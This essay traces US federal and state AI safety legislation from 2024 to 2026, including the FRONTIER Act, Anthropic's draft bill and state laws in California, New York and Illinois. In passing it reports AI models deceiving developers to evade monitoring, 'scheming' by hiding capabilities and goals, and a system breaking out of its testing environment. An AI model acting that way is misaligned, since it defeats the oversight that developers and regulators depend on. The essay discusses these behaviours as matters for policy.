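In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have set federal rules for frontier developers and, in exchange, overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One of those laws was a California measure that requires developers to post summaries of their training data, which is among the closest things in American law to the data documentation Mitchell wanted.

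DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft also included older bipartisan proposals, among them whistleblower protections and a statutory basis for CAISI. Some in the industry complained about an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the override of state laws and strengthening federal powers.

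On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), using the same 10^26 threshold as the Senate bill. What a company must do depends on its size:

- A large developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, and pay an outside auditor every year to check that it had.
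- A very large developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. An organisation with a federal licence would also assess whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

The second check matters because an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own policy can do little about a weak policy. OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into a week, and staff disagreed about whether that was long enough. An auditor could have objected only if the company's framework had set a minimum testing time, but a licensed assessor could say that the framework should have set one.

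However, the assessor would apply a loose standard. Under the bill, a company's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Toner had wanted a definite standard that a model must meet before launch. Weighing the hope of new medicines against a small chance of mass deaths could justify almost any answer, and the developer will usually know more than the assessor about both the benefits and the risks.

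The bill addresses several of the insiders' more specific concerns. A developer's framework would have to cover how the developer protects model weights from theft and how it decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. Reportable incidents would include stolen weights and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. According to BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

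Under the bill, a new Commerce Department under secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would write the rules and license the assessors. The bill would not create the independent body that Saunders and the 2023 framework had in mind. Its strongest independence rules apply to the assessors, who would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry.

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee, where it is listed as pending (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Eleven other AI measures cleared committees over the summer but had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Energy and Commerce chairman Brett Guthrie would not promise a date for a vote on a bipartisan bill to regulate AI and said it might not come until the following year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*).

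### Anthropic's alternative

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluation. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. He quotes a lawyer's prediction that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". This is a real danger when companies choose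 their own evaluators, and it is why the FRONTIER Act has licences.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that, under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures. The main difference is that Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public.

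One reasonable argument for involving a judge is that an official who can suspend a product by order might use that power to punish a company the president dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the administration had targeted it. But under the draft, the court must weigh the harm of blocking a model and need not weigh the harm of leaving it available. A judge would also have to settle technical disputes that divide specialists, perhaps within days.

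Hashim found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its treatment of company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and AI became an issue in the race for Senate Democratic leader. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted a plan from the first day that would include outside evaluation of models and rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on systems that improve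 themselves without people.

Van Hollen responded with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set rules quickly. The FRONTIER Act and the Risk Evaluation Act will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

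### California's veto and three state laws

State legislators got further than Congress, although they began with a defeat. Twelve days after the insiders testified, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Newsom objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. By his reasoning, a small model in a hospital or a power station might be more dangerous than a large one that writes emails. He also thought the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".

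Saunders and Kokotajlo had publicly supported SB 1047 before the hearing, but Newsom's objection to the bill partly resembles Mitchell's testimony. She wanted developers to consider each situation in which people might use a model, and she preferred models built for particular tasks. A legislator could therefore base quite different laws on the same hearing, though Mitchell's approach doesn't justify the veto, because a state can regulate both risky uses and very powerful models.

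After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier AI. The group published its report in June 2025, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, used its recommendations in a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but they do not have to hire an auditor.

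New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations before she signed the act in December, and the final text is much closer to that of California's law. The act still creates a state office to oversee large developers, a modest version of what Saunders had asked Congress to set up.

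Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

Together these laws would have made some of what Saunders and Toner described easier to discover. From 2028, for example, an auditor in Illinois might find that a developer had skipped a promised test. None of the three laws specifies how long a test should take or gives the state routine power to approve a launch.

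Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override all three state laws, according to Hashim. The FRONTIER Act would introduce licensed assessors and emergency orders, which no state has, but it would bar states from passing stricter rules on the same risks. Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on how strictly the Commerce Department would use its powers, which could change with each president.

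### Did the hearing influence any of this?

Judging by the dates, most of these measures probably resemble the testimony because legislators and witnesses were using ideas that were already common, rather than because legislators listened to the witnesses. The senators' 2023 framework already included licensing, liability, outside audits, watermarks and an oversight body. In June of that year, CSET's executive director had suggested to a House committee that an agency could "license AI software", so Toner's own institute had helped to spread some of these ideas well before she testified.

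The text of the Risk Evaluation Act doesn't show whether the testimony influenced it. The opening section, which explains why Congress should act, mentions no hearing or witness, but bills seldom do. The bill's definition of an incident includes an AI system hiding "its true capabilities and objectives", which resembles Saunders's warning about systems that hide misbehaviour. But the bill calls this "scheming behavior", a term Saunders did not use at the hearing. Apollo Research had drawn wide attention to scheming with experiments on deceptive models in December 2024, so the drafters may well have taken the idea from that work.

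The FRONTIER Act's sponsors gave their reasons publicly. The announcement from Representative Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, saying that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Another sponsor, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned the 2024 hearing. A month later, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

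The break-in can't fully explain the bill, because the first draft came out in June, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft appeared shortly after Illinois legislators passed SB 315 and the White House issued an order on AI security. The draft's audit rule could have come from Illinois as easily as from anything senators heard in 2024. The announcement also lists "model cards" among the bill's requirements. Mitchell helped invent model cards, but they were standard in the industry long before she testified, so their inclusion shows the influence of her research more than her testimony.

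Changes in political control also had a large effect. Blumenthal spoke of introducing a bill while his party controlled the Senate, but four months later it no longer did. The bill he and Hawley eventually wrote had no licensing regime and no new agency, which suited a Congress suspicious of both. Public opinion has since moved toward regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, which gives senators a reason to act that doesn't depend on the testimony.

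If the testimony influenced any legislation, it was most likely the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, since the 2023 framework did not mention whistleblowers. But the insiders' open letter had argued for whistleblower protections before the witnesses testified.

The letter that Trahan and Senator Warren sent to Altman in the summer of 2024, which relied on the insiders' warnings, may have mattered more than the hearing. Trahan, who later wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, had therefore taken up the insiders' complaints before Toner and Saunders testified to the Senate. Hashim partly credits employees' warnings, along with a summer of incidents with rogue AI, with making stronger laws possible by October 2026. He was writing about people who had spoken out that year, when legislators could compare insiders' warnings with an actual break-in.
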